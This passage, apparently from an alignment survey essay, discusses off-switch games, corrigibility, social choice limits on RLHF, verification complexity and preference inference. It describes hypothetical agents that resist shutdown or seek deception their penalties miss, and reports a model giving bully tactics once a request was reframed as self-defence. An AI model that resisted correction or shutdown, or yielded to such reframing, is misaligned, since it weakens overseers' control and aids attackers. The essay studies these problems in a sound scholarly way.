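| Defer to a human who errs a fifth of the time | 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 |

The robot gains by deferring because the human has information that it lacks. It doesn't need a reward for shutting down, so nobody has to set that reward at the right level.

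If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, the human can't tell it anything new. Acting at once yields 10, while deferring to the human, who errs a fifth of the time, yields 8 on average. With these payoffs, acting at once is better whenever the robot is more than about 89% sure that the action is good.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) drop the original model's assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution, and study how its incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty and on the human's irrationality. Too much uncertainty is also a drawback, because the robot keeps asking and gets little done.

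The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), gives two reasons why an agent might not defer. First, it might not value learning. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs in the standard way never expects to lose by receiving free information, but some other decision rules, including some that avoid risk, can lead an agent to refuse it. Second, an agent that values learning may still be unsure that deferring will reveal what people want, because a person may choose badly. Neth shows that deference depends on assumptions about both points, but does not show that agents will usually refuse to defer.

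Soares and colleagues had raised a more basic problem, that designers may misdescribe what the agent should be uncertain about. Their example is an agent that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but doesn't know what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It isn't uncertain about whether to maximise internal satisfaction, so people's objections don't give it a reason to stop.

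Some researchers combine several of these changes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI assists a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. A solution must ensure that the AI never tries to block a shutdown the person wants. Non-Archimedean utilities are scores under which no amount of a lesser good can make up for losing a greater one.

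### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi uses a similar ranking to construct an agent that is provably corrigible. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives up the assumption that one reward function should cover everything. His agent has five separate scores, in order of priority:

1. deferring to people
2. preserving their access to the off switch
3. telling the truth
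4. avoiding large side effects
5. doing its task.

Each score is weighted heavily enough that no possible gain on the scores below it can make up for a loss on it. This works only if the task score has an upper limit. If the task can add at most 1 point and disobeying an order subtracts 100, disobeying always lowers the total. With an unlimited task score, a large enough gain would outweigh any fixed penalty.

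Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game where the players cannot observe everything. He extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. A real system would have to learn the five scores and would plan imperfectly, so the extended result gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation that depends on the size of the learning and planning errors.

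The guarantee depends on whether the scores measure what their names suggest. Soares and colleagues had warned that a penalty for deception gives an agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the penalty doesn't cover. Ranking truthfulness above the task makes the penalty decisive whenever it applies, but doesn't help with deception that the score doesn't detect. A learned score with a small average error can also be badly wrong in a rare situation.

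Nayebi also considers an adversary who can rewrite the agent. He proves that no program can decide, for every altered agent, whether that agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof is a reduction from the halting problem, much like the proof for containment.

The problem becomes decidable if the checker only has to consider a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that an efficient randomised procedure can then certify the agent's safety, and that a zero-knowledge proof can let an outsider verify the result without revealing the agent's inner workings. An agent that disables its off switch one step after the limit would still pass, so its operators would have to stop it or check it again before the limit, and prevent anyone from altering it between checks.

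## Theorems about conflicting values, and which requirement to relax

An agent that always defers to people still needs a way to act when they disagree. Several theorems show that no method of combining people's wishes, or of pursuing several aims together, has every property we might want. Brcic and Yampolskiy suggest using such theorems as constraints that narrow the search for a solution without committing anyone to one option. Someone then has to choose which requirement to relax.

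### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about methods that turn individual rankings into one ranking for the group. With at least three options and at least two people, no such method meets all of these conditions:

1. It works for every combination of individual rankings.
2. It ranks all the options consistently, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
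3. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
4. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B (independence).
5. No single person's preferences always decide the outcome.

Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three answers that a chatbot could give.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
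| 3 | C | A | B |

Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore ranks the answers in a circle, which breaks the second condition. Awarding two points for first place and one for second avoids the circle, and all three answers tie on 3 points. But if group 2 then moves A from third place to second, A beats B by 4 points to 3, even though nobody has changed their mind about which of the two they prefer. This breaks the independence condition.

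Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward function learns to predict their choices, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. Because a reward function gives each answer a number, it can't reproduce the circle. It must either contradict a two-thirds majority on some pair or score the answers equally. If developers place no limit on the form of the reward function and people compare every pair equally often, the standard method ranks answers exactly as the points system does. The result then depends on which other answers the developers included. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites 2025 work that reweights the standard method to make it robust to near-copies of an answer.

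Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often majority preferences form a cycle. Majority voting produces no cycle if the answers run from least to most cautious and everyone prefers answers closer to their own favourite. The theorem also assumes that a single collective ranking has to serve everyone. A chatbot can avoid this by giving different people different answers, unless one rule has to apply to all users, such as a rule about what the model will refuse to do.

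Another reply is to ask how strongly people feel. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) suggests that AI systems may escape Arrow's theorem because they may not have to treat different people's preferences as incomparable. Suppose the three groups rate the answers from 0 to 10.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
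| 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 11 |

B wins, and the comparison between A and B no longer depends on C. But adding the scores assumes that a 10 means the same to everyone. It also rewards exaggeration, because group 1 can get its favourite, A, by falsely rating B at 0. People who know that their ratings will shape a widely used model have a reason to exaggerate.

### When a learned reward overrules everybody

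RLHF can go wrong even when the majority's preferences are consistent. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear reward functions, which multiply each feature of an answer by a weight and add up the results. They test methods of choosing the weights against two requirements, Pareto optimality (Arrow's third condition) and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires the method to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, whenever a linear reward function can express such a ranking.

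The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, fits the weights to people's comparisons. It penalizes the reward function whenever it ranks two options differently than a person did, and the penalty grows with the gap between the options' rewards. Ge and colleagues prove that this method fails both requirements, as does nearly every other method with a convex penalty (one that grows at a steady or increasing rate).

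The table shows a small example based on their proof. Each answer has two features, which 60% of people weight at 1 and 4 and the other 40% at −1 and 0. The method uses only people's rankings of the answers, and its best fit gives the features weights of about 0.22 and 0.09.

| Answer | Features | Score for the 60% | Score for the 40% | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
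| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | 1, 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the learned reward ranks c above c′. Most comparisons are between answers that are far apart, such as a and c, and fitting them determines the weights. The small difference between c and c′ hardly affects the fit, so the method gets that pair wrong.

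The theorem does not establish how often this happens with real data, and in this example the learned rewards of c and c′ are very close. Real reward models also learn their own features. When the form of the reward function is unrestricted, the standard method satisfies Pareto optimality but still fails majority consistency.

The two requirements don't conflict, so developers can keep both and change the method. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that counts how many other answers each answer beats in a majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top, at each place choosing the answer with the most wins that a linear reward function can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. A computer can apply the rule efficiently, but it needs the majority preference on every pair of answers, and a real annotator compares only a few pairs. The rule also gives up separability, which means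 that two groups that produce the same ranking separately can produce a different one when combined.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than the standard linear model on synthetic and real preference data. The algorithm accepts incomplete rankings and majority preferences that form a cycle.

### Objectives that cannot rank every outcome

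Better information about preferences would not remove the conflicts that most concern Eckersley. They come from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that four conditions on such comparisons are incompatible:

- **Quality:** some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
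- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding more people with lives worth living does not make an outcome worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** take a happy group and any lower level of welfare. If enough people live at the lower level, putting both groups on a level in between is at least as good.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** between two populations of the same size, a perfectly equal one is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.

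Suppose that a million people at welfare level 100 are the kind of population the quality condition describes, and that lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

1. Raise the million to 101 and add a huge group at level 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse.
2. Put everyone at level 2. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion makes this at least as good.
3. Raise everyone to level 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better, so the huge population at level 3 is better than the original million.
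4. But by the quality condition, the original million are at least as good as any population at level 3. This is a contradiction.

Any objective that consistently ranks every pair of outcomes must therefore violate one of the four conditions. Eckersley thinks this matters for systems that allocate medical care or control weapons, since their decisions affect who lives and for how long. The theorem matters much less for a system that translates documents. Learning the objective from people doesn't help if the learned objective still ranks every pair, because people's judgements contain the same conflict. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between aims such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but the theorems about populations don't prove this.

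Some philosophers reply by dropping one of the conditions. Those who drop the quality condition accept what others call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller and very happy one. An AI built with this objective would have to act on that conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into an AI while people disagree so much about which one is right.

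He would instead stop requiring the objective to rank every pair of outcomes, much as Thornley does to make agents neutral about shutdown. With a partial ordering, the system can treat two outcomes as incomparable. At least two of the four comparisons in the cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the other three would settle it by transitivity.

The system could also give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link in a cycle of n links, so the probabilities of breaking the links add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. In the example above, which has four links, the system must give at least one condition a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

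The drawback is that the system can't always determine what to do. Eckersley considers several options for these cases, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and accepts that none is ideal. Doing nothing, for example, is also a choice when a hospital has one bed and two patients. He also conjectures that powerful agents would be less inclined to disempower others if they were unsure of their aims. That would depend on what the agents were unsure about. The agent that Soares and colleagues imagined was unsure only about which drug would satisfy people most, and it still had a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

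### Agreeing on a process

People who disagree about values may still agree on a fair way to settle the matter. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) proposes aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Gabriel and Keeling argue that targets such as "what the user intends" or "helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance when an AI's actions affect several parties, and fail to justify its behaviour to the people affected, who may hold different values.

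Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. Arrow's theorem makes the objection more specific, because it applies to any process that ends by combining people's rankings. The objection is not fatal, since people accept election results although every voting system breaks one of Arrow's conditions, and discussion can change people's rankings before they vote. But the designers must still decide who takes part and how the process ends, and a minority may get principles that it rejects.

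In another reply, from 2025, Dai and Xiao argue, according to Großmann, that developers of responsible AI can manage conflicting objectives jointly without resolving the conflict. A hospital, for example, could track survival, waiting times and fairness separately and adjust its system whenever one became unacceptable. Großmann agrees that people can build useful systems with inconsistent aims, but points out that somebody has to keep making value judgements. Developers who take this approach also give up the hope of a fixed specification that a verifier would only have to check once.

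### How much communication agreement takes

Even people who are willing to agree have to exchange information first. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives a lower bound on how much. In his model, N participants, both people and AI systems, must approximately agree on M objectives with high probability. For some objectives and starting beliefs, he states, any method of reaching agreement must exchange at least

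Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits,

where ε is the largest disagreement they will tolerate. The symbol Ω means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

With 10 objectives, 100 participants and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 10 × 100² × 6.64, or about 664,000 bits, if the constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2. That is 83 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. With a million participants, it rises to about 8 terabytes, which modern computers can still handle, though people would have to supply the information.

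A situation described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states. If people needed a separate objective for each state, reaching agreement would take far more communication than anyone could manage. Nayebi argues in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* that giving the participants more computing power or making them more rational can't remove the need for so much communication.

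The N² factor is less convincing. It grows like the number of pairs of participants, but a group can often have one member collect everyone's views and send out the result, so the number of messages grows only in proportion to N. The bound also describes the worst case, and people who start with similar beliefs may need to exchange much less.

The obvious way to reduce the work of reaching agreement is to have fewer objectives. Nayebi's corrigible agent, for example, has only five scores. But an AI aligned with a short list has no reason to protect values the list leaves out.

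### Advice that helps both sides

Developers can agree on what they want from an AI and still find that their goals conflict. Most want it to help people protect themselves without helping anyone attack others. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) illustrate this conflict with two prompts in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to expect a coworker to do this to them and asked how to recognise it, the model described the likely tactics, which a bully could also use.

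To find out whether a cleverer answer could avoid the problem, Mattsson and colleagues model it as a game between a defender and an attacker, who choose their actions at the same time. Whatever one gains, the other loses. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice, and they ask whether it can meet three requirements:

1. The advice lets the defender work out her best strategy in every game.
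2. In at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
3. The AI doesn't know who is asking, so both players get the same advice.

They prove that the three can't all hold if the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, as well as any problem no harder than computing a determinant, such as solving a system of linear equations. The theorem covers all games except special cases that a tiny random change to the payoffs would remove.

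A small game shows how the proof works. A guard can protect one of two warehouses. She loses 3 if an attack succeeds at the north warehouse, 1 if it succeeds at the south, and nothing if she is guarding the warehouse that is attacked. Her best strategy is to guard the north three quarters of the time, which limits her average loss to 0.75 wherever the attack comes. The attacker's best strategy is to attack the north with probability q = 1/4, which solves 1 − q = 3q and makes her average loss the same whichever warehouse she guards.

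Anyone can solve this game without advice. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones are worth using. The defender's best strategy shows which of her options to use, and the attacker can find his by checking which attacks do best against that strategy. Then he only has to solve linear equations.

The theorem is interesting only if solving the whole game is harder than solving linear equations, which computer scientists believe but haven't proved. If it isn't, the attacker needs no advice. The assumed gap is also fairly narrow. An ordinary computer can solve both problems in a reasonable time, and they differ in how well many processors can share the work. Mattsson and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for a game in which finding the attacker's best strategy without advice is probably much harder. In that game, the defender divides resources of different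 strengths between two targets, and solving it involves working out whether the resources can be split exactly in half.

The theorem counts the attacker learning his best strategy as harm, even if the defender loses no more as a result. The guard who follows the advice limits her average loss to 0.75 no matter how much the attacker knows, so the advice may still be worth publishing. But publishing it would put people who never saw it, or couldn't act on it, at greater risk.

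The result is less bleak when the players lack information rather than computing power. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations, which only the AI can tell apart. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the outcome, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If the AI reveals everything, the defender's average payoff is 0.5, the same as with no advice. If it identifies the situation only when the defender's choice matters, her average rises to 0.75 and the attacker learns nothing he can use. But finding the best policy for what the AI should reveal can be computationally hard.

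An AI that shares the defender's aims can also make her worse off if the attacker knows how it behaves. In another example, where one side's gain is not always the other's loss, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without the AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. If the AI announces her strength whenever that would deter him, he infers from its silence that she is weak and launches a major attack. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. An AI that could commit in advance to staying silent would prevent this.

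Developers can meet any two of the three requirements by relaxing the third. They can check who is asking, and some already restrict their most capable models to approved organisations at first. These checks shut out honest users who lack approval and may require users to give personal information, and attackers can pretend to be defenders. Developers could also make the advice less precise, but honest users would then get less help, and competition discourages companies from doing this. Or they can publish the advice and accept that attackers will read it, as security researchers do when they disclose a software flaw so that people can fix it.

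## Whether it helps that real computers are finite

Most of the proofs about containment and verification rely on the halting problem, which assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. But a real computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it gets no new input, it must stop or return to an earlier state within 2^m steps. If it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same steps forever, so observing it until then shows whether it will ever stop or perform a forbidden action. Critics can therefore object that undecidability is a property of idealised machines and is irrelevant to AI systems that run on real hardware.

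In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), the preprint of their paper on machines that halt, Melo, Máximo and colleagues reply that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one, which needs a still bigger one to check it, and so on. But size is a smaller obstacle than they suggest. If a program uses m bits of memory, a checker can simulate it in m bits and count its steps in another m, so it needs little more than twice the memory. The regress also ends quickly, because the checker is a short program that people can prove correct by hand. The real obstacle is time, because even one kilobyte of memory, or 8,000 bits, has about 10^2408 states, and the checker may have to step through most of them.

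### Trying every input

Trying every input of a system that always halts is rarely practical because, as Melo and colleagues point out, an input of L bits has 2^L possible values.

| Input | Number of cases | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |
| A grey image of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades | 10^1888 | More than 10^1871 years |
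| A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^5000 | More than 10^4983 years |

If a language model reads 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and each can be any of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible prompts. Faster hardware hardly helps with checking them all, since a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more bits of input in the same time.

Melo and colleagues recommend designing systems that halt within a tractable number of steps. They give 2^80 steps as an example, in contrast to the 2^1,000,000 states of a one-megabit memory. At a billion steps a second, 2^80 steps would take 38 million years (see the table), so a practical limit has to be far lower.

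A proof can cover every case without checking each one. In Melo and colleagues' cat example, the final step keeps outputs between 0 and 1, which guarantees a valid probability for all 10^1888 images. The number of cases is a problem only when no such proof exists or nobody can find one.

### What a time limit changes

Suppose a rule forbids some action during a program's first T steps. Whether a program obeys this rule is decidable, because a checker can run the program for T steps and see if it takes the action. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can get the answer sooner for every program by reading the code instead.

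1. Take a checker D that always determines correctly whether a program performs the forbidden action within T steps.
2. Write a program d that runs D on d's own code and the limit T.
3. If D permits d, then d performs the forbidden action at once. If D forbids d, then d does nothing.
4. If D answered early enough for d to react within T steps, D would be wrong. Since D is always right, it must take too long for d to use the answer.

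The program d is short because it contains only D, a few instructions and the number T, which takes just 40 bits to write even if T is a trillion. D must therefore use a fixed fraction of the limit on some very small programs. The fraction depends on how many steps d needs to simulate one step of D. If d needs ten, D must run for about T/10 steps.

So in the worst case, a check that is always right takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox for T steps and blocking the forbidden action if it comes up. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes make a mistake or decline to answer. If the limit is an hour and the gatekeeper needs to check only one input, the check takes about an hour, which is manageable. It becomes impractical when the limit is enormous or the gatekeeper has to consider every possible input.

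Pérez-Acle also applies the theorem to a machine with m bits of memory by setting T to 2^m. The checker must then take on the order of 2^m steps on some program. But that program contains the checker, so it may need more than m bits. For programs that do fit in m bits, he proves instead that an always-correct checker needs more than m − c bits of memory, where c depends on the length of the checker's code. Computer scientists expect that checking all these programs also takes exponential time, but nobody has proved it.

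### How hard neural networks are to check

The program d is designed only to make a checker fail. Complexity theory, which studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, has results about the kinds of network that people use.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Does this network ever give a harmful output?" is in NP for many networks, because a single harmful example proves that the answer is yes. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete. No known method quickly answers every instance of an NP-complete question, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

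Großmann reports that Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and passes that input along. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. If we know which units are on, the network becomes a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of on and off.

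Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, asks the reverse question, whether a system is safe on every input. He argues that this question is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question whose "no" answers have short proofs. His result covers systems flexible enough to reproduce any yes-or-no function on a given number of inputs, and he holds that it still applies when people tolerate a small error. Yao infers that a safety check for a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe.

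Finiteness could help, but these theorems don't establish whether it would for a typical network. Großmann calls them worst-case results and notes that model checking, which tests whether a system obeys rules about its behaviour over time, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more. Yet engineers have used model checking successfully on hardware and software for decades, as Yao himself acknowledges.

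Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have a still harder worst case. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified kind that reads a text of any length and either accepts or rejects it. In each attention layer, every position in the text draws information from one other position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the transformer's size. This is a firmer result than NP-completeness, because mathematicians have proved that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no fast general solution.

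The proof relies on counters. In one example, the text must list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter after each. The transformer compares each number with the one before it and rejects the text if any are out of sequence. Bergsträßer and colleagues then arrange such lists in rows and have the transformer compare each entry with the one above it. A fairly small transformer can use these comparisons to reject every text shorter than 2^(2^n) symbols and still accept some longer one. If n is 10, the shortest accepted text has more than 10^308 symbols.

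Nobody can type a prompt that long, and real language models read only a limited number of tokens at a time. If a harmful prompt has to fit within that limit, running the model on it once is enough to prove that it is harmful. The problem is then back in NP, provided we count the limit as part of the model's size. So finiteness helps here, though NP-complete problems are still hard. It helps less with agents that summarise their earlier work and carry on, because their full history can be much longer than anything the model reads at once.

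Agarwal's (2026) *No Certificate for Alignment* starts from similar results. Deciding whether a system has an alignment property on every input is at least as hard as any problem in NP for feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers once, and is undecidable for Turing-complete architectures. Agarwal concludes that verification can't be sound, general (covering every input) and tractable at the same time. It can have any two of these properties. Trying every input is sound and general but takes too long. Checking only a small range of inputs can be sound and tractable but isn't general. Testing a random sample is quick and draws on the whole range of inputs but may miss a failure.

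This limit applies if the verifier has to settle the question for every network. Like Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper, a verifier can avoid the limit if it is allowed to reject some safe networks. It is much harder to say whether such a verifier could be useful for a property as broad as alignment.

### Do safe systems have zero volume?

Yao also makes an argument about finding a safe system rather than checking one. He claims that the set of safe policies has measure zero, meaning it takes up no volume in the space of possible policies, and compares finding one to hitting an infinitely thin target.

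The claim is false for some simple systems under Yao's own definitions. He measures harm by a system's output alone and calls a policy perfectly safe if no input leads to a harmful output. Suppose a controller multiplies its input, a number between 0 and 1, by a weight w, and only outputs above 10 are harmful. If w can be anything from 0 to 20, every weight up to 10 is safe, so half of the possible controllers are safe. The same can hold for a large network. If its outputs stay well away from the harmful ones for every input in a bounded range, small enough changes to its weights leave it safe, so the safe settings have nonzero volume.

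Yao's plain-language summary adds an assumption that the controller doesn't meet, which is that the safety rule depends on facts about the world missing from the training data. An AI that recommends drugs without knowing patients' allergies would break such a rule under most policies. But it would be safe, though not very useful, if it referred every patient to a doctor. The argument is better evidence that an AI needs the relevant information than that safe systems hardly exist.

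Even if safe settings had zero volume, that wouldn't make a safe system hard to find. A line has no area, so a random dart will almost certainly miss it, but anyone can easily touch a point on it. Developers deliberately choose a safe design when they add a filter or a fixed final step. On a real computer, each weight also has only finitely many possible values, so the most Yao could show is that safe settings are a small share of the total.

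### One finite system, or all of them

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that undecidability comes back even if every system is finite. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects and the relations between them, such as cities and the roads that join them. Some sentences of first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about "every" and "some" object, are true in all finite structures. Trakhtenbrot proved that this property is not confirmable, by another reduction from the halting problem.

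1. For any machine M, write a sentence that describes a complete run of M: its moments in order, its starting state, each step according to M's rules, and a moment at which M stops.
2. A run that stops is finite. If M stops, some finite structure therefore fits the description, and if M runs forever, none does.
3. The denial of the description is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever.
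4. A procedure that confirmed all such truths would also confirm that M runs forever, which no procedure can do for every machine.

Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible combination of hardware and environment. He accepts that a developer can decide by exhaustive search whether a system is safe in any one structure. But no algorithm can decide, for every safety property, whether it holds in all finite structures. He concludes that Melo and colleagues have only moved the problem from one finite system to the collection of all finite systems.

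Most developers don't need a certificate for that whole collection. A company that sells a system for three kinds of computer needs three certificates. Melo and colleagues proposed building particular systems from proved parts, not certifying all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita demands more because a system may modify itself into a configuration that nobody has checked, but this can't happen if the developers keep the code and hardware fixed.

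It may be possible to prove even a guarantee that covers infinitely many finite cases. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every sentence, but many individual sentences, such as "every finite queue has somebody at the front", have easy proofs. The Dafny proof that Tegmark describes likewise covers the addition of numbers of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita's other argument, which matters more in practice, is about a single finite system. He states that checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard even for such a system, and compares this to chess. An exhaustive search of the roughly 10^44 chess positions would find the best move in each, but nobody could ever finish it. He overstates the point when he writes that, if P ≠ PSPACE, some specifications can't be checked in less than exponential time. That assumption rules out only methods whose running time grows no faster than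 some fixed power of the problem's size. He adds that only worst-case specifications need be this hard.

### What neural network verifiers can prove

Despite these results, researchers have built tools that verify neural networks. Many of these tools work with ranges of values instead of single inputs. Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes max(0, x) and max(0, −x) with two ReLU units, and adds the two outputs. We want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

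Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so a first calculation shows only that the sum is at most 2. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, the second unit outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0, so the sum is again at most 1. Two short calculations therefore cover infinitely many inputs. Some problems, however, require the verifier to split on many units, and each split can double the number of cases.

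In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a contest between seven such tools on 25 sets of problems. In a typical problem, the tool has to prove that a network will classify an image the same way after any small change to its pixels, or find a change that alters the classification. The tools ran on rented cloud machines, and the time limits for each set of problems could total at most six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points, no answer earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150, so a tool did better to give up than to guess. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates the ranges on graphics processors and splits the problem when they are too loose.

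The networks varied greatly in size. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each have five inputs and 300 ReLU units. They are small enough for a tool to prove how a network will respond in a whole class of situations, such as when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 138 million weights, but tools had to verify only how it responds to changes to particular images.

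A proof about one image covers far more cases than anyone could test. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 image can stay the same or become one shade lighter or darker, the image has up to 3^784, or about 10^374, versions. That is still a tiny share of the about 10^1888 possible images. The proof shows only that the network gives all these versions the same label, which may be wrong.

One entrant, NNV, includes a statistical method that handles large networks and inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The software behind α,β-CROWN can handle transformers, but Bergsträßer and colleagues consider transformers largely out of reach of current verification. Some published language models have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16, and their safety is much harder to specify than the requirement that a label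 stay the same.

### What would settle the question

Questions about any one fixed, finite system are decidable, so the remaining disagreement is about how much computation it takes to answer them. The worst-case theorems can't resolve this because they don't show whether training produces networks like those in the proofs. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode very large counters, since these may be easier to verify. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact encodings. If researchers found these counters in trained language models, the theorem would become a practical concern.

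Competition results could provide more direct evidence. VNN-COMP, which scheduled its seventh contest for July 2026, could ask entrants to verify the same property on increasingly large transformers and record how long each takes. If the time roughly doubled with each added layer, verifying a full-sized language model this way would be hopeless. If each layer added about the same amount of time, the result would be encouraging. A proof that some useful property holds for every prompt a widely used language model can read would show that 10^5000 cases do not prevent verification of that property. Showing the opposite would require a theorem that verification stays hard for every architecture that can do the same work.

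## Whether behaviour and feedback can reveal what a person or a system is aiming at

Developers can prove that a network meets a specification only if someone can write that specification, and nobody can write one for an aim as broad as "do what this person wants". Developers therefore try to learn such aims from people's choices and ratings, then test the trained system to find out what it aims at. Both steps infer an aim from behaviour, and several theorems show that very different aims can fit the same behaviour.

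### One choice, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who wants to learn a person's reward function from her actions. They separate what she wants from how she decides. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies an action for every situation. Her planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward function.

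Suppose a woman can have cake or salad, and takes the cake.

| Explanation | Value of cake | Value of salad | How she chooses | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes what she values more | Cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes what she values less | Salad |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever its value | Either |
| Tempted | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to anything sweet, then takes the higher | Salad |

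All four explanations predict that she takes the cake, but they imply different ways to help her. Watching her for longer doesn't settle which is right, because an observer can always assign a value of 1 to her actual choice in each situation and 0 to everything else, and call her perfectly rational. Reversing both the values and the planner, so that she seeks the lowest value, makes her perfectly anti-rational with the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy if there are no restrictions on the planner, so the problem remains even if the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation.

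If the observer can assume that she is rational, watching her choose in enough different environments reveals her reward function, apart from details such as its scale that don't affect her choices. This result depends on the assumption about her planner.

### Why simplicity does not decide

Scientists often reject a contrived explanation because a simpler one fits the facts equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs its planner and reward function, and show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the wrong ones.

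1. Take the shortest program for any explanation that fits the woman's behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy, so a slightly longer program outputs the policy.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into the "rational" explanation, by giving a value of 1 to whatever the policy does. The "anti-rational" and "indifferent" explanations are just as easy to produce.
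3. These three explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any explanation takes only a few symbols, so the true explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple.

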